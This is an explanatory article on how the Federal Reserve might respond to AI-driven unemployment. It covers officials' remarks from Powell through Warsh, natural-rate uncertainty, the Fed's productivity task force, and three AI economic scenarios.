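Jason Furman, who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, takes a position between these views. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026), he wrote in November that he believed AI was beginning to raise productivity a little, but that the signs were "debatable and not large".

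He found a clearer effect from companies' spending on AI. Using the Fed's model of the economy, he estimated that data center construction and the accompanying stock market boom had raised US output by about 0.6 percent and lowered unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points. Because the investment boom adds jobs, a steady national unemployment rate could hide some job losses from the use of AI. Those losses might become visible if the boom ended.

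Jefferson similarly distinguished current AI spending from later productivity gains. On 13 November 2026, in a speech called *New technology, old questions*, he said that AI could raise the economy's capacity "substantially but gradually" (EconoTimes, 2026, *Jefferson Says AI Investment Is Adding to U.S. Inflation Pressure*). Six days later he said that AI investment was already pushing up inflation, while the productivity gains that might bring it down would come only "in the future" (Schneider, 2026, *Fed's Jefferson says AI boosting inflation, productivity impact possible 'in the future'*). Like Powell in June 2025, he did not say when he expected those gains to arrive.

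## Whether the Federal Reserve can respond to job losses from AI

Powell told senators that interest rates were the Fed's only tool for dealing with AI's effects on the labor market. This is nearly true, because although the Fed can also buy bonds and announce its plans for the policy rate, both work mainly by changing borrowing costs. Lower borrowing costs don't give a bookkeeper the skills to work as an electrician. How much the Fed could do about job losses from AI depends on how many of them lead to cyclical unemployment, which comes from weak spending, and how many lead to structural unemployment, which comes from a mismatch between unemployed workers and the available jobs.

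### From a rate cut to a job

When the Fed cuts its policy rate, households and firms borrow and spend more. The effect is larger if investors expect the cut to last, because mortgage and corporate bond rates then usually fall too. Shares and houses tend to rise in price, which makes their owners more willing to spend, and the dollar tends to fall, which makes American exports cheaper abroad. Builders and manufacturers get more orders than their staff can fill, so they hire. The new employees spend their wages, and shops and restaurants hire as well. Much of this takes a year or more.

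Rate cuts work well against cyclical unemployment. After a slump, a furniture maker has idle machines and former carpenters looking for work. When orders return, it rehires the carpenters at about their old wages and has little reason to raise its prices.

Now suppose the people out of work are bookkeepers whom AI has replaced. A rate cut still brings orders to builders, but the builders need electricians, and few bookkeepers can do that job. The builders outbid one another for the existing electricians and raise house prices to cover the wages. Much of the extra spending goes into higher prices, and the Fed may have to raise the rate again to bring inflation back to 2 percent.

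AI could weaken the effect of a rate cut in two more ways. If a firm gets more orders for work that AI can do, it may buy more computing time instead of hiring. Cheaper borrowing also lowers the cost of building data centers, so a rate cut might speed up automation. Nobody knows how large either effect would be.

But job losses from AI would probably also cause some cyclical unemployment. Bookkeepers who lose their jobs eat out less, and restaurants lay off waiters whose skills are still useful. A rate cut can help the waiters. It might also help some of the bookkeepers, because employers who can't find experienced staff become more willing to train people. Acting early matters because people who are out of work for years lose skills and contacts, and their unemployment can become structural. Powell's answer therefore understated what interest rates can do.

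The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *The Impotence of Being Kevin Warsh* is more pessimistic than Powell was. It questions whether the Fed's tools and concepts still fit an economy reshaped by AI, and describes interest rates as losing their power. If interest rates are losing their power, the Fed would struggle to help even the waiters.

### Six percent unemployment

Suppose unemployment rises from 4 to 6 percent. The Fed can safely try to reverse only the part above the lowest rate that can last without pushing up inflation, which economists call the natural rate of unemployment:

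room for the Fed = actual unemployment − lowest sustainable unemployment

If unemployment is 6 percent and the lowest sustainable rate is still 4 percent, the Fed can sustainably lower unemployment by 2 points. If automation has raised the lowest sustainable rate to 5.5 percent, the Fed can lower it by only 0.5 points. In a labor force of about 170 million, the Fed could help 3.4 million people in the first case and 850,000 in the second. The other 2.5 million or so would need new skills, a move to another region, or new kinds of work that suit the skills they have.

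The Fed can't observe the lowest sustainable rate. It has to infer it from wages and prices, which takes time, and it may act on the wrong figure:

| | True lowest rate is 4% | True lowest rate is 5.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Fed assumes 4% | It aims for 4%, correctly | It pushes unemployment 1.5 points too low and inflation rises |
| Fed assumes 5.5% | It leaves 1.5 points of avoidable unemployment | It aims for 5.5%, correctly |

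If the Fed wrongly assumes that the sustainable unemployment rate is 4 percent, everyone faces higher prices. If it wrongly assumes 5.5 percent, about 2.5 million people who could have had jobs stay out of work. Fed officials were too pessimistic in the late 2010s, when unemployment fell well below the rate most of them had thought sustainable and inflation stayed low.

This is why Senator Blunt Rochester's question about full employment deserved a fuller answer. The Fed could raise its estimate of the lowest sustainable unemployment rate from 4 to 5.5 percent without a vote in Congress. It would then meet its employment goal with 2.5 million more people out of work. The new estimate might well be correct, in which case keeping the old one would cause inflation without creating lasting jobs. But those 2.5 million people would then be mainly Congress's responsibility, and members would need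 to know that. FOMC members' projections have long included an estimate of longer-run unemployment, which would show the change but not the reason for it.

### What a playbook could contain

Powell was right that retraining is a matter for Congress and employers. But Foster had also asked about monetary policy, and the Fed could do a good deal on its own without a new law. It could decide in advance which figures would lead it to change its estimate of the lowest sustainable unemployment rate. If electricians' wages soared while bookkeepers couldn't find work, that would suggest a mismatch between skills and jobs, whereas a fall in vacancies in every trade would suggest weak spending. The Fed could also consider how far to cut interest rates while it was still unsure, and how quickly to reverse course if inflation picked up. Because it supervises banks, it could examine what would happen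 to them if many well-paid professionals stopped paying their mortgages.

In Powell's defense, nobody knew in June 2025 whether AI would eliminate 100,000 jobs or 10 million, and a precise plan for one outcome would be useless for the other. If the Fed published a plan for 15 percent unemployment, investors and employers might mistake it for a forecast, and some employers might stop hiring. Advising Congress on retraining might also put the Fed's independence at risk.

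These are good reasons to avoid a detailed public plan and to stay out of retraining, but the Fed can still prepare its own decisions. It already tests large banks every year against a hypothetical deep recession, and few people mistake that scenario for a forecast. Powell could have explained to Foster how the Fed would distinguish structural from cyclical unemployment without committing to any future interest rate.

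### Cook, Barr and Jefferson

Lisa Cook, a member of the Fed's board, came closer to such an explanation three weeks after Powell testified. In *AI* (Cook, 2025), a speech to economists, she said AI would probably make workers more productive and change the tasks in their jobs, and might replace some jobs while new ones appeared. She said these changes could affect "our notion of maximum employment" or the Fed's estimate of the natural rate. She called a successful response to the disruption extremely important, but said it "lies outside the mandate of monetary policy".

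Cook agreed with Powell about who should help displaced workers, but added that the employment goal might change. If it does, the Fed has to set its policy rate differently, which is within its mandate.

Cook also gave a better answer than Powell to Blunt Rochester's question about how the Fed was measuring AI's impact. Fed economists had used a language model to build a real-time measure of layoffs from companies' notices. An economist at the St. Louis Fed and two colleagues were running a repeated survey of AI use and had found that generative AI was spreading at work about as fast as the personal computer had.

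She drew on the Fed's own experience with AI to give several reasons why organizations adopt it slowly. Staff need training, and they learn largely by trying things out and comparing notes. Waiting can also be sensible because some of what people learn soon goes out of date. For example, elaborately worded prompts that had worked well with older models were no longer necessary with newer ones. This supports Powell's view of adoption, though waiting becomes less attractive once rivals are profiting from the technology.

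In May 2026, Cook told an audience at Stanford that Fed policymakers were "deeply engaged" with the subject (Cook, 2026, *The opportunities and risks AI presents for the economy and financial system*).

Michael Barr, another member of the board, was more willing than Powell to discuss what governments and employers might do. Axios' *Fed governor Barr* (2026) reported that he said in February 2026 that the extent of the disruption would depend partly on whether society invested in creating jobs, training workers and connecting them to new jobs. He did not endorse a bill, so a Fed official can apparently discuss retraining in general terms without taking sides in Congress.

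The same Axios report cites surveys in which firms expected AI to reduce their employment by almost 1 percent over three years. If everyone affected stayed in the labor force and found no other work, the unemployment rate would rise by roughly one percentage point, which is half the rise in the example above and far below Amodei's forecast.

Philip Jefferson, the vice chair, said in November 2026 that AI might also lead to higher interest rates. *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI’s potential economic impact* (Rugaber, 2026) reports that if AI permanently speeds up productivity growth, firms will want to invest more and compete for funds, which could push rates up even if inflation falls. A policy rate that would once have held back spending might then fail to do so. The Fed could still cut the rate in a slump, and would have more room to cut before reaching zero.

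### Warsh's first hearings

Kevin Warsh had drawn the opposite conclusion about interest rates before he became chair. In a November 2025 *Wall Street Journal* article, he called AI "a significant disinflationary force" and argued for lower rates, according to The Star's *Fed races to adapt to AI promises and pitfalls for jobs, inflation* (2026). He reasoned that when workers produce more per hour, firms can meet higher demand without raising prices. MeriTalk's *Federal Reserve Nominee Warsh Says AI Is Reshaping the Economy* reported that Blunt Rochester asked him at his confirmation hearing in April 2026 what would happen to policy if the productivity surge did not happen.

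Warsh was optimistic about AI in his first weeks as chair. On 1 July he told a conference in Portugal that the United States would probably be a "big winner in the medium-term" and that the AI revolution was only in its "first or second inning", according to The Pulse of NH's *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh says US likely ‘big winner’ in AI race* (2026).

Warsh testified to the House on 14 July and to the Senate the next day. He discussed AI prominently in his prepared statement, whereas Powell had left it out of his a year earlier. Warsh called business investment the most striking feature of the economy. Spending on high-tech equipment had grown by nearly 25 percent in a year, three times as fast as spending on equipment overall. He was reassuring about jobs, saying that unemployment was low and layoffs were relatively few. He did not credit AI with the recent growth in productivity, which he said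 had begun before firms adopted the technology.

Warsh also told the senators he expected the AI boom to raise measured prices over the next 12 months. He argued that a one-time rise need not become lasting inflation, because higher prices lead producers to supply more, according to *Warsh*, Axios' report on the hearing.

Raphael Warnock, a Georgia Democrat, cited a Bloomberg estimate that AI spending had reached about 8 percent of US output, and asked what would happen if the AI companies never became profitable. Warsh said that investors would stop funding them and some of the spending would end. When Warnock asked about ordinary people's jobs and retirement savings, Warsh replied that "booms and busts do not help the real economy", but did not estimate the damage, according to the transcript in *Warnock Pushes Federal Reserve Chair Kevin Warsh to Implement Artificial Intelligence Policy*,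 from Warnock's office.

In February Warnock had introduced the Investing in Tomorrow's Workforce Act, a bill to spend more on training workers. Powell had this kind of measure in mind when he told Foster that the playbook was in Congress's hands.

### The task force

Warsh had set up five task forces to review how the Fed works, including one on productivity and jobs. According to his statement, that task force would study what new technology means for the country's productive capacity and workers, and what that implies for the Fed's employment and inflation goals. Foster had asked Powell for much the same analysis. Axios reported that Warsh gave the task forces six months, so their findings should arrive around the end of 2026.

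Warnock objected that all three people Warsh had chosen to lead the work were technology executives who had worked for or with AI laboratories, and he asked whether anyone would represent workers. Warsh answered that one of the three was an academic who had written extensively about how earlier technologies displaced labor. He added that they were "not the deciders", since he and the other 18 participants in the Fed's rate-setting discussions would judge their conclusions. Warsh's point about who decides is fair, but the people who write a report still choose much of the evidence in it.

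One of the task force's leaders is Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm, Andreessen Horowitz, invests in technology companies. In October Warsh said he would attend the task force's November hearing to listen to a broad range of people, according to Reuters' *Warsh to attend Fed jobs and productivity task force hearing* (2026). The San Francisco Fed's *Productivity and Jobs Task Force Conference* (2026) lists 13 outside speakers, including company heads, several economists and a former commerce secretary, but nobody from a trade union.

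### "Super intelligence"

The agenda calls AI "super intelligence", or SI. Researchers usually reserve that term for AI far more capable than people, but the Fed now uses it for any AI, so the new name doesn't indicate how capable the Fed thinks the technology is. In September 2026 President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" where the law allows, according to the Chinese financial site Eastmoney's *美联储主席谈AI三种结局* (2026). On 28 August, Warsh (2026) still used "artificial intelligence (AI)" in *In Our Time*.

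### Three scenarios

Warsh opened the conference in San Francisco on 16 November 2026, and the Fed published his speech as *Opening remarks by Chairman Warsh* (2026). He said that the Fed's staff had begun to use simplified economic models to work out what AI might do. Inquisitr's *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh maps 3 AI scenarios, including job losses* (2026) quotes his descriptions of three possible outcomes:

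- AI raises productivity, and workers and owners of capital share the gains. Growth stays above its long-run average and the country remains close to full employment.
- Growth is also above average, but AI displaces some workers. Automation and the difficulty of changing jobs push unemployment above the level consistent with full employment.
- AI disappoints investors after heavy spending. Share prices fall, the economy slows and unemployment rises more noticeably. The economy eventually recovers, but without the productivity gains.

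The Fed is best equipped to respond if AI disappoints. Falling share prices and canceled data centers would weaken spending, but most of the people out of work would have skills that employers wanted once spending recovered. Rate cuts could restore much of the lost spending and employment, as in an ordinary recession. If AI succeeds and displaces workers, rate cuts would help much less, because spending would already be strong and much of the unemployment would be structural. Powell's answer to Foster therefore applies more strongly the better AI is at replacing people.

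Pringle (2026), in *Kevin Warsh has Fed staff building Wall Street-style contingencies for AI outcomes*, reports that Warsh called these "illustrative scenarios, not forecasts" and added that the most accurate scenario was probably one the staff had not drawn up. He was as unsure about the future as Powell had been, but he was still willing to describe a bad outcome in public. The scenarios are only part of what Foster wanted. They describe what might happen to the economy, while a playbook would also cover how the Fed might respond. Rugaber reports that Warsh did not comment on the next steps for interest rates.

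He also left out inflation, which many of his colleagues partly blamed on AI. Data centers had sharply increased demand for chips, electronic components, electricity and copper, and in October smartphone prices rose at the fastest pace on record. Rugaber noted that many members of the rate-setting committee were ready to raise the policy rate again, possibly as early as December. If AI started to cost many people their jobs while data center construction was still pushing up prices, the Fed's two goals would conflict, and it might be unable to cut rates even to help the waiters.
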